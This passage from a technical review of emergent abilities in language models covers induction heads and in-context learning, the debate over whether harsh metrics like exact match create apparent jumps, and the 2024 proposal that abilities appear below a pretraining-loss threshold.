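Here $k_j$ is the ordinary key, $k_{j-1}$ is the key of the preceding token, and $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns during training. The function $\sigma$ turns $\alpha$ into a proportion between 0 and 1. If the proportion is close to 1, the head works normally. If it is close to 0, the key at "Lovelace" is almost the same as the key of "Ada", and a query from the second "Ada" can match it directly. The modification replaces the previous-token head, so induction no longer needs two layers.

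One-layer models with smeared keys went through the abrupt change that ordinary one-layer models lack. Two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than ordinary two-layer models trained the same way. The paper states that this also holds for larger models, but presents results only for one- and two-layer models.

This experiment also weakens the alternative explanation. A one-layer model has no other layer, so learning to combine layers can't have produced the change there. However, smeared keys give every head access to the preceding token, which might help some mechanism other than induction. The researchers concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning, and that larger models may well use other mechanisms too.

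The third test disabled one attention head at a time in trained models and measured the token-loss difference again. The study did this more than 50,000 times, across heads and checkpoints, running the model twice each time. The first run recorded where every head attended. The second set one head's output to zero and forced all the others to attend where they had before, which separates the information a head passes on from its influence on where later heads attend.

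In small models made only of attention layers, disabling the induction heads removed almost all the in-context learning, from the start of the change to the end of training. Disabling most other heads increased the token-loss difference, apparently because the model could predict some tokens from either general knowledge or context, and damaging its general knowledge left more for context to contribute. A model can thus score higher on this measure by becoming worse at prediction, which is a reason not to treat it as a general measure of ability.

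Most transformers also contain MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), blocks between the attention layers that process each position separately. MLPs make the effect of removing a head harder to interpret. An MLP may depend on two heads but still work well enough with one, or it may malfunction because its input has shifted, even if the missing head played no part in in-context learning. The results for small models with MLPs mostly resembled those for models without them, but removing one induction head from a six-layer model had the opposite effect.

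*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, explains why smeared keys are better evidence than head removal of where the ability comes from. Removing a head from a finished model shows that the model needs it at that checkpoint, but not that the model gained the ability because the head formed. Smeared keys change when the mechanism can form, and when the ability appears changes too.

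Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The researchers removed no heads from the large models, because the computation required grows faster than model size. They also had only 14 or 15 checkpoints per model, so two changes appearing at the same time is weaker evidence that they are linked. The case that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models therefore depends on the resemblance between large and small models. Large models go through a similar change, with similar values before and after it, and form induction heads at about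 the same time. But they also have many more heads, which might support other mechanisms that small models have no room for.

### From copying to few-shot learning

Repeating a name is much simpler than learning a task, so the paper also tried to show that induction heads can do more than copy. It examined heads that passed the test on random tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model, and found one that also helped with translation. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, this head attended from each word to the word in the earlier languages whose meaning should come next, even where the word order differed.

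Another head handled a task much like a few-shot prompt. Each line of the text contained two words and a label, such as "June grape: 1" or "blue pear: 3". The label was 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. At the colon, where the model must predict the label, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct category. For "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", even though "grey bird" has a word in common with it.

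The mechanism could plausibly handle these tasks, because if the vectors represent meanings as well as exact tokens, a query can match something *similar* to the current token, and the head can then pass on what followed it. However, the examples cover only a few hand-picked heads. Their attention patterns show that they could help with such tasks, but nobody can tell how much the model's answers depended on them without removing them. The examples also don't show when in training the more abstract behaviour began, so they can't connect the 2.5-to-5-billion-token window to few-shot learning.

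### Does in-context learning need 2.5 to 5 billion tokens?

According to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), the change that Olsson's group found has become a standard reference point for claims that abilities emerge during training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports a window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens for a particular set of models and doesn't claim that it is universal. Barez and colleagues also describe it as the window "in the models studied". There are several reasons to doubt that every language model acquires in-context learning in this window, most of them given in the original paper.

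The paper's main text puts the change at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, but its description of the small models puts theirs at about 1 to 3 billion. Later papers have repeated both ranges, and Aoyama and colleagues cite the finding as 1 to 3 billion. The small models' range is better measured because they have a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens. The large models' checkpoints come at doublings of the number of updates, which for most of them means checkpoints at 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. Only the one at 4.3 billion falls between 2.5 and 5 billion, so these checkpoints aren't enough to confirm where that range begins or ends.

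The study also can't distinguish a threshold in tokens from one in updates, because both the small and the full-scale models processed about a million tokens per update, at least for the first 2.1 billion tokens. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is therefore also one of roughly 2,400 to 4,800 updates. Aoyama and colleagues later found that the token count at which induction heads form depends on both batch size and context length, but not on model size.

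All models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order, so a particular stretch of text could also have triggered the change in all of them at the same point. The evidence is mostly against this. Small models trained only on books went through a similar change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. The heads even continued to develop when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in part of the critical period. The paper concludes that the change occurs spontaneously once training tokens reach "a critical threshold". But if the heads can develop with most of the text masked, a threshold in the number of updates would fit at least as well.

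The training schedule is harder to rule out. Training often begins with a warm-up, a period in which the adjustments to the model's weights start very small and grow larger. In the small models, warm-up lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens, so it overlapped with the start of their 1-to-3-billion window. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change that coincided with the jump, and warm-up may well not be its cause. But a model can't learn much while the adjustments are tiny, so a shared warm-up could delay the jump by a similar amount in every model. Olsson and colleagues also trained each model only once, so their results don't show how much the timing would vary with different random starting weights.

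The smeared-key experiment is direct evidence against a universal token count. Two-layer models with the modification went through the change after fewer tokens than identically trained two-layer models without it, so the number of tokens needed must depend at least partly on how hard it is for a given design to express induction.

Finally, the window describes when the token-loss difference changes, and few-shot accuracy behaves very differently. After the change, the token-loss difference was about 0.4 nats in both the 13-million-parameter and 13-billion-parameter Anthropic models. The GPT-3 models cover much of the same size range, but the smallest could hardly add two-digit numbers even after training on sixty times as many tokens as the upper end of the window. Nobody measured whether it went through the same early change, but if it did, the change was not enough for it to learn to add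 from examples. Induction heads may be a necessary step towards few-shot learning, but function vector heads, the task-encoding heads that Yin and Steinhardt disabled, matter more for few-shot accuracy.

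## 2023: the argument that the metric creates the jump

Researchers scored most abilities on the 2022 lists with rules that give full credit or none, unlike the token-loss difference. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford University argued that such rules had created the jumps.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that large models do these tasks better than small ones. They propose that a model's chance of getting each token right improves smoothly with scale, and that three choices by researchers can make this improvement look sudden: using a harsh metric, using too few test items to catch the small models' rare successes, and testing too few large models to show the rise in detail.

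### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Suppose the loss on each token of an answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-b}.$$

Here $b$ sets how fast the loss falls, and $c$ is the model size at which it equals 1 nat. The probability of the right token is then $p = e^{-\ell(N)}$, which rises smoothly towards 1. Exact match on an answer of $L$ tokens requires every token to be right. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of this is

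$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L = \exp\left[-L\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-b}\right].$$

The gentler metric in the paper is the *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. If the model's only errors are wrong tokens in the right places, the average distance is about $L(1-p)$, which falls in a straight line as $p$ rises. For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics compare as follows:

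| Probability of each right token, p | Loss per token (nats) | Exact match, p⁵ | Token edit distance, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The first two steps down the table each raise $p$ by the same amount and lower the edit distance by one token, but exact match rises by 14 percentage points on the first step and 42 on the second. From the exact-match scores alone, the model in the top row seems hardly able to do the task, although it gets half the tokens right.

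In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete jumps steadily higher, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once the jumps approach a metre.

The length of the answer also moves the threshold. The formula for exact match can be rearranged as

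$$\exp\left[-\left(\frac{N}{c\,L^{1/b}}\right)^{-b}\right],$$

which is the curve for a one-token answer with $c$ replaced by $c\,L^{1/b}$. On a logarithmic axis of model size, the five-token curve therefore has exactly the same shape as the one-token curve but lies further to the right. If $b$ is one half, a model needs 25 times as many parameters to reach the same score on five tokens as on one. In this model, long answers produce more striking jumps because the available models then cover the flat start of the curve as well as the rise. The probability $p$ is itself the one-token curve, so it would also look sudden on a plot that began with small enough models.

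Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, derive the same factor in a bound on the scale at which exact match passes a given threshold. Two tasks that depend on the same per-token improvement may therefore appear to emerge at different scales because one has longer answers. The algebra is the same when scale is measured in training tokens instead of parameters, so the factor matters for the claim that few-shot learning appears at a fixed number of training tokens.

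### What the formula assumes

In a footnote, Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but they defend the formula by saying it reproduces the general shape of the published curves. Arithmetic shows how independence fails. A model that never carries would answer 4237 + 5487 with 9614 instead of 9724, getting two digits wrong for the same reason.

In an extreme case, a model might get every token right on 70% of the items and every token wrong on the rest. Its $p$ and its exact-match score would both be 0.7, but the formula predicts an exact-match score of 0.17. When errors cluster in the same items, exact match stays closer to $p$, and the metric distorts the curve less than the formula suggests.

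The assumption that the loss falls smoothly is a bigger problem. Scaling laws describe the average loss over ordinary text, but the formula uses the loss on the tokens of one task. That loss per token must fall 69-fold to get from the top row of the table to the bottom. Kaplan and colleagues found that the average loss falls 5% with each doubling of parameters. At that rate, a 69-fold fall would take about 80 doublings, but GPT-3's eight sizes span between ten and eleven. The loss on arithmetic must therefore have fallen far faster than the average loss, and the scaling laws don't guarantee that it fell smoothly. The paper presents the power law only as an illustration, which is fair, but researchers then have to measure whether the loss falls smoothly on each task.

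The three-digit addition scores that Brown and colleagues published for GPT-3 allow a rough check. If the formula holds, the negative logarithm of the exact-match score equals $L$ times the loss per token, so taking logarithms undoes the effect of the metric. This quantity falls only from 6.2 to 4.7 as the parameter count grows 54-fold, from 125 million to 6.7 billion, and then drops to 2.5 at 13 billion. No single power law fits both stretches, so a bend remains after the correction. However, the bend may come from guessing rather than a change in the model's skill. The smallest model got about four of 2,000 sums right and the 6.7-billion-parameter model got about 18, and partly informed guesses could account for many of these. Guessing would make the smallest models look better than they were and flatten the start of the curve.

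### Multiple-choice questions and small tests

Wei and colleagues had doubted the metric explanation mainly because jumps also occur on classification tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the usual score for these tasks is as harsh as exact match. The *multiple-choice grade* is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise. The Brier score uses the probabilities themselves. In the form given in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), it is

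$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(y_{ij}-\hat{p}_{ij}\right)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of questions, $C$ is the number of options, $\hat{p}_{ij}$ is the probability the model gives to option $j$ of question $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 32% to the right option, 36% to a wrong one and 16% to each of the other two. A slightly larger model assigns 36% to the right option and 32% to the first wrong one, with the other two unchanged. The multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score improves only from 0.64 to 0.56.

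Multiple-choice grading explains why a model's answer to one question changes suddenly from wrong to right, but not why many answers change together. A benchmark score averages over many questions. If they differ in difficulty, the answers will change at different scales and the average will rise gradually. The average jumps only if the right option becomes more probable than the others on many questions at about the same scale, which is roughly what Wei and colleagues saw on three classification tasks.

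Small tests can also make a weak ability look like no ability. The *resolution* of a test is the smallest difference in score it can register, or one divided by the number of items. A score on a 100-item test can't fall between 0 and 1%. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time would score exactly zero on about nine in ten such tests, and researchers would need about 3,000 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Such a model may still have some ability, because a 25% chance of getting each token right gives an exact-match rate of only 0.1% on five-token answers.

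### GPT-3's arithmetic, rescored and retested

The first of the paper's three tests used the four GPT-3 and InstructGPT models that OpenAI then offered to the public, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The researchers asked them to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. The researchers then scored the outputs by token edit distance, and performance improved gradually with model size. Because the outputs were the same, the metric accounts for the whole difference between the two plots.

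They also generated more test problems to measure low accuracies more precisely. Every model, including the smallest, scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts. The above-chance scores are probably the most damaging result for the original claim, since the 2022 definition requires the ability to be absent in smaller models. On these two tasks, the smaller models sometimes succeeded, but so rarely that a smaller test could miss it.

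The evidence for smoothness is weaker. The curve has only four points, and the two largest models differ 26-fold in size, so the data can't establish whether it is smooth or sharp. Berti and colleagues object that the paper compares the data with the formula only by eye, without error bounds or statistical tests. They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis on the plot with more test data. For several answer lengths, that axis makes a rise in accuracy from below 10% to nearly 100% at the last step look modest. A logarithmic axis is reasonable for checking for geometric decline, but for a reader interested in what the models can do, the jump is still large.

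### Which metrics show emergence on BIG-Bench

Most of the other models on the 2022 lists were private, so the second test reanalysed published results. The researchers computed an emergence score, the same quantity as BIG-Bench's breakthroughness, for combinations of task, metric and model family. They reasoned that if emergence were a property of the models, a model family that showed it on a task should show it under every reasonable metric. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench tasks name as preferred, at most five showed any sign of it. The researchers also checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, had labelled by hand. Those cases involved only four metrics, and two of them, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

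Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses each metric. The 39 metrics include specialised measures that few tasks could use, such as a gender-bias score, and the count weights these the same as exact match. If nine tenths of all tasks used exact match or the multiple-choice grade, about nine tenths of the emergent tasks would too, even if the choice of metric had no effect on emergence.

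According to Berti and colleagues, the paper counts a combination as emergent only if its emergence score exceeds 100, but they suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

A more direct check used LaMDA's outputs, which were available through BIG-Bench. The researchers took tasks on which the LaMDA family showed emergence under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This is the same kind of controlled comparison as the one on GPT-3's arithmetic, and it uses the kind of task that Wei and colleagues had relied on. However, Berti and colleagues count only three tasks on which changing the metric removed emergence. They add that another task, on Swahili proverbs, showed no jump under the original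 metric either.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that anyone who searches enough combinations of task, metric and model family will find some jumps by chance. They put the number of combinations on BIG-Bench at around a million, but their figures (220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families) multiply to about 88,000. That is still enough to find jumps by chance, especially on tasks with few questions.

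### Jumps made to order in vision networks

In the third test, the researchers tried to create emergence in computer vision models. They chose vision because, as far as they knew, nobody had observed abrupt transitions in these models' abilities.

They began with small autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then try to rebuild it. The average squared error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of images whose error fell below a cut-off $c$:

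$$\text{Reconstruction}_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2 < c\right],$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $\hat{x}_i$ is the network's version of it, and the bracket counts as 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For some values of $c$, the same networks now seemed to acquire the ability to rebuild images all at once.

The other two experiments tested transformers that classified handwritten characters and convolutional networks that classified handwritten digits. Both improved steadily with size when the researchers scored one image at a time. The improvement looked sudden when the researchers used the equivalent of exact match, giving credit only if a model classified every image in a group correctly.

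These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can produce a convincing emergence plot, even from networks whose underlying error falls smoothly. They are not evidence of what caused any particular jump in a language model. The researchers had measured the vision networks' smooth improvement, but nobody had made the equivalent measurement for most abilities on the 2022 lists.

### The whole answer is often what matters

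Jason Wei replied in May 2023, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei sees little use in giving it partial credit and thinks any amount would be arbitrary. Berti and colleagues similarly criticize edit distance. If the right sum is 9724 and each digit is a token, the answer 2724 is wrong by only one token but by 7,000 in value.

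This reply shows that the jump can matter to users whatever its cause, but it doesn't dispute the explanation of the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues partly concede that the jump can matter. They say that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that they know of no study of whether people's judgements of quality also have thresholds.

Barak's essay on Windows on Theory extends the argument to real tasks. Many of these, especially those that involve reasoning, require a long series of steps, and one mistake can ruin everything that follows. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 50 steps without error about 8% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 95% of the time. Exact match follows the same power law, but here the law comes from the task, so a more lenient metric would not make the failed attempts useful. Barak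 accepts much of the analysis but concludes that not all emergent abilities are mirages.

### Smooth in hindsight is not the same as predictable

Schaeffer and colleagues describe the rescored curves as smooth and predictable. Their critics mostly dispute the predictability. In Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objected that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. In that sense, Li said, the abilities are "still unpredictable".

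Wei agreed that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if researchers could use it to forecast the metric they care about. They would use small models to predict a large model's loss on a task, then convert that loss into an exact-match score. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that this worked.

Barak adds that it may be hard because using the formula requires knowing the steps, and people often can't break a task into simpler, predictable parts until they have seen it solved.

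These objections don't undermine the explanation of why the jump is sharp, but they show that this explanation doesn't automatically make the jump predictable. The formula does give a forecast if $p$ follows a simple law and the length of the answer is known, but the evidence in 2023 was that such curves fitted well enough after the fact.

Wei also answers the complaint that a denser series of models would remove the jump. A model with 1,000,001 parameters presumably won't be far better than one with 1,000,000, so every curve is smooth at a fine enough scale. But if performance is flat up to some size and then rises, extending the flat part still gives the wrong prediction for larger models. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two denser sets of models from a public leaderboard, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks.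 That supports the suspicion that sparse sampling exaggerates jumps, although pooling many model families could also hide jumps that occur at a different size in each family.

### Jumps that a gentler metric leaves in place

The rescored tasks were a small sample, and Wei points to others whose performance curves don't become smooth. One BIG-Bench task asks models to transcribe text into the International Phonetic Alphabet. Loss on the correct answers is a continuous measure, but its curve still bends sharply on this task. Wei also cites the 2022 finding that some jumps remain when answers get partial credit.

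That finding is less secure than it sounds, because a metric can give partial credit and still be harsh. BLEU, a common score for translations, compares the runs of one to four words that an answer shares with a reference. Schaeffer and colleagues point out in an appendix that a perfect three-word answer scores zero because it contains no run of four. In their simulations, another partial-credit metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, falls sharply when the error rate per token rises only from 5% to 10%. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation as evidence from a continuous metric, but that metric was BLEU, so the same doubt applies. It doesn't apply to the phonetic task, where the bend is in the loss.

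Wei's best examples are probably tasks with U-shaped scaling, where performance falls over several model sizes and then rises sharply. The formula $p^L$ rises whenever $p$ rises, so it can turn a gradual improvement into a sudden one but not into a decline. If exact match falls as models grow, then under the formula the probability of the right tokens must have fallen too. On multiple-choice questions, a wrong option may have gained probability relative to the right one. In either case, the models' behaviour on the task changed direction, regardless of the metric.

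### How a smooth metric can hide a change

A harsh metric can invent a jump, but a gentle one can also conceal a change. Zhao gives the case of a benchmark that mixes easy and hard items in proportions $\pi$ and $1-\pi$:

$$A_s = \pi A_s^{\text{easy}} + (1-\pi)A_s^{\text{hard}}.$$

Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on the easy items and rises from 10% to 30% on the hard ones, the average stays at 45%, so the plot is flat even though performance changed considerably on both halves. If accuracy then returns to 80% on the easy items and reaches 50% on the hard ones, the average jumps to 65%, which looks like a new ability appearing suddenly. Changes can also cancel out in an average of Brier scores or losses, so using a continuous metric does not prevent this.

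A continuous metric can also change abruptly. In an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, Barak describes networks learning parity, where the task is to determine whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd or even. Both the error rate and the loss drop abruptly during training, while the weights on the relevant bits change more gradually. The learning therefore looks more or less sudden depending on which quantity one plots, and smooth improvement in one of them is weak evidence that a jump in another is an illusion.

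A fairer test would keep the strictness of exact match but remove its cut-off. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* does this by taking the loss on the worst token of each answer and averaging over the test:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{t}\ \ell_{i,t},$$

where $\ell_{i,t}$ is the loss on token $t$ of answer $i$. One badly wrong token still ruins the answer, as in exact match, but a small improvement in that token now improves the score slightly. When the researchers trained many small transformers on addition from different random starting values, the runs still fell into separate groups of successes and failures under this metric. The cut-off in exact match can't have produced that division.

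### What a jump in exact match can prove

The negative half of the argument, that a jump in exact match is not by itself evidence of a jump in the model, can be shown mathematically. Alpay and Alakkad prove a general version of Zhao's pass-mark case, in which the steps in the underlying quantity can be arbitrarily small. In their example, confidence at scale $\lambda$ is $1 - 1/\lambda$ and the pass mark is 0.9. Between $\lambda = 9$ and $\lambda = 10$, the score goes from 0 to 1 while confidence rises by only 0.011. Anyone who claims a jump in the model therefore has to show it in some other way.

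This argument doesn't rule out real jumps, and the paper's wording became more cautious. A May 2023 draft by Schaeffer and colleagues describes metric choice as "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". The final version describes it as "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". It also states that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that some jumps may come from real breaks in the scaling law and others from the metric.

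Alpay and Alakkad's theorem suggests that a jump under a continuous metric would be stronger evidence of emergence, because such a metric can't turn small steps in the underlying quantity into a large jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports a change on MMLU that remains under the Brier score, which is continuous. Barez and colleagues conclude that metric choice explains some reported cases but not all, since other researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in the internal workings of models during training. They regard it as an open question which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

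## 2024: training loss proposed as the threshold in place of size or tokens

A model can reach a given pretraining loss by being larger or by training on more text. If abilities depend on loss, the number of parameters or tokens at which they appear will differ between model families, as it does on the 2022 lists, but each ability might appear at the same loss in every family.

### Equal perplexity, equal accuracy

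Early support for this idea came from OPT, a family of models that Meta trained on 300 billion tokens each. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) tested checkpoints of six OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to a loss of 2.08 nats and means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

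Each checkpoint was tested on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, with two worked examples in the prompt, and its accuracy was averaged across tasks. The curves for the six model sizes largely overlapped when accuracy was plotted against perplexity, but separated when it was plotted against tokens seen, with larger models consistently more accurate after the same amount of text. At equal compute, smaller models did better than larger ones, except for the very smallest. In this family, neither a number of tokens nor an amount of compute corresponds to one level of few-shot accuracy.

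One reason may be that models of all sizes learn much the same things in the same order. The 1.3-billion-parameter model stopped improving on some tokens after a tenth of its training, and the larger models had stopped improving on those tokens too. But Xia and colleagues generated texts to which small models assign a higher probability than large ones do, and perplexity on these texts followed overall perplexity less closely, so two models with the same average loss can still differ in what they predict well.

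They also looked at six tasks with high breakthroughness. Accuracy on these rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, but it grew continuously over training. The same tasks seem to jump when one compares finished models. They found no abrupt change like the one Olsson's group reported, and took this as support for the argument that most jumps look smooth when measured finely enough.

### Three long runs and 28 short ones

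In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI proposed in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that some abilities appear only when a model's training loss falls below a threshold. They trained models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and one with 32 billion on 2.5 trillion, testing a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on between 33 and 500 billion tokens. Each of these had a training schedule planned for its own token count, so the comparison doesn't rely on checkpoints from unfinished runs.

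The 12 tests cover six kinds of task, each in English and Chinese. The tasks include general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA in English), questions about a passage (RACE), exams (MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval) and maths word problems (GSM8K and a Chinese translation of it). The researchers tested the models by prompting them, without further training.

On all 12 tasks, models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size or token count. When performance was plotted against compute, the three large models followed separate curves on most tasks. The training text was English and Chinese in a four-to-one ratio, and a single loss for the whole mixture predicted performance in both languages.

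On eight of the tasks, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, C-Eval and the two versions of GSM8K, all three large models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 nats, and then improved gradually. Three BIG-Bench tasks from the 2022 lists also showed a turning point.

The evidence for a shared turning point is weaker than the evidence for the general correlation. None of the 28 smaller models clearly scored above chance on the four hard tests, so the claim that models of different sizes start improving at the same loss depends on three training runs. The four tests are also closely related, since one is a translation of another and the other two are multiple-choice exams.

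Du and colleagues could confirm only the general correlation between loss and performance in other model families, because the largest Pythia model never rose above chance on MMLU or GSM8K and Meta had not released the checkpoints for its LLaMA models. They found that Pythia models of different sizes follow the same curves. Most of the LLaMA points, which they read off published plots, do too, but the largest LLaMA model did worse than smaller ones at the same loss early in training.

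### Emergence defined by loss

Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. If chance performance counts as zero, performance at loss $L$ is

$$\text{performance}(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ rises as the loss falls. Nothing in the formula requires a jump at $\eta$. If $f$ starts from zero, the curve only bends, and a bend followed by a gradual climb is what the researchers saw. The definition therefore keeps the idea of a fixed point but demands much less sharpness than the word "emergent" suggests.

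It also explains why researchers had seen thresholds in model size. When every model in a family trains on the same number of tokens, the loss depends only on the number of parameters $N$:

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$, $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The loss is then below $\eta$ only if

$$N > N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

A family like GPT-3 would therefore seem to have a threshold in parameter count. Training on more text would lower $L_\infty$ and move the threshold to smaller models.

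The researchers repeat Wei and colleagues' point that nobody can extrapolate from flat scores, but a shared threshold would still make large models more predictable. The 1.5-billion-parameter model passed the turning point in a run that used about one eighteenth as much compute as the 32-billion-parameter run. Someone could have used that smaller run to forecast the loss at which the larger model would start to improve.

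### The turn under continuous metrics

To answer the argument that metrics create the jumps, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability the models gave the correct option stayed at chance until the loss fell to the same threshold, then rose. The Brier score is harder to interpret because it improved even before the threshold, but the researchers argue that this early improvement does not reflect knowledge of the answers.

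Consider a model that always gives each of four options a probability of 25%. Its Brier score is

$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75.$$

On a four-option test where each option is correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has a Brier score of 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option equal probability scores 0.75. A model could therefore halve its score by learning only to stop favouring A, without using the question. The models tested did better than uniform guessing, with scores below 0.75, only after their training loss passed the threshold.

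They apply the same reasoning to the BIG-Bench tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had made LaMDA's jumps disappear. They guess that the published scores were divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model scored above chance on the four tasks shown. This point is weaker, because the result fits equally well with a score that improves smoothly and happens to pass chance at the largest model.

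Their objection to Xia and colleagues is stronger. That group had also tracked the perplexity of correct answers, which improved smoothly on almost every task. But a multiple-choice test requires a model to find the correct option more probable than the wrong ones, and all the options can become more probable simply because the model has become better at predicting text of that kind. Xia's plots show the perplexities of the correct and wrong options falling together for most of training and separating only near the end.

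Du and colleagues report continuous measures only for the two exams. They scored GSM8K by exact match, so the original argument about metrics could still apply to those results.

### How many tokens it takes to reach a loss of 2.2

A threshold in loss rules out a single threshold in tokens, and the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues gives an idea of how far apart the token counts could be. Their original fit has $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the loss added by its finite size is $A/N^{a} = 0.308$. To reach a total of 2.2, the loss added by finite data must fall to $2.2 - 1.69 - 0.308 = 0.202$, so

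$$D = \left(\frac{410.7}{0.202}\right)^{1/0.28} \approx 660 \text{ billion tokens}.$$

The same calculation for the other two sizes gives the following:

| Parameters | Loss added by model size (nats) | Tokens to reach 2.2 | Compute by 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.31 | 660 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ |
| 6 billion | 0.19 | 130 billion | 4.7 × 10²¹ |
| 32 billion | 0.11 | 56 billion | 1.1 × 10²² |

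To reach a loss of 2.2, the smallest model needs nearly 12 times as many tokens as the largest. After 130 billion tokens, the 6-billion-parameter model would reach that threshold, while the smallest would have a loss of 2.32 and the largest 2.12. A model with fewer than about 340 million parameters would never reach 2.2. The compute needed varies only by a factor of 2.3, which may be why compute thresholds can look reasonable within a limited range of sizes.

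These figures are only an illustration, because they come from a fit to DeepMind's models and text and don't describe the models that Du's group trained. That group's separately trained 6-billion-parameter models were still near chance on the hard tests after 250 billion tokens. The figures are also sensitive to the fit's constants. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives about 1.5 trillion, 110 billion and 40 billion tokens, so the smallest model would need 38 times as many as the largest.

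### The same loss on different text

The 2.2 threshold doesn't carry over to other models, because loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens, and a model has an average loss of 2.2 nats per token, or 550 nats in total. If another model gives the passage the same probability but its tokenizer makes only 200 tokens, its loss is 2.75 nats per token, even though it predicts the passage equally well. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes of text, but the result still depends on which text they use.

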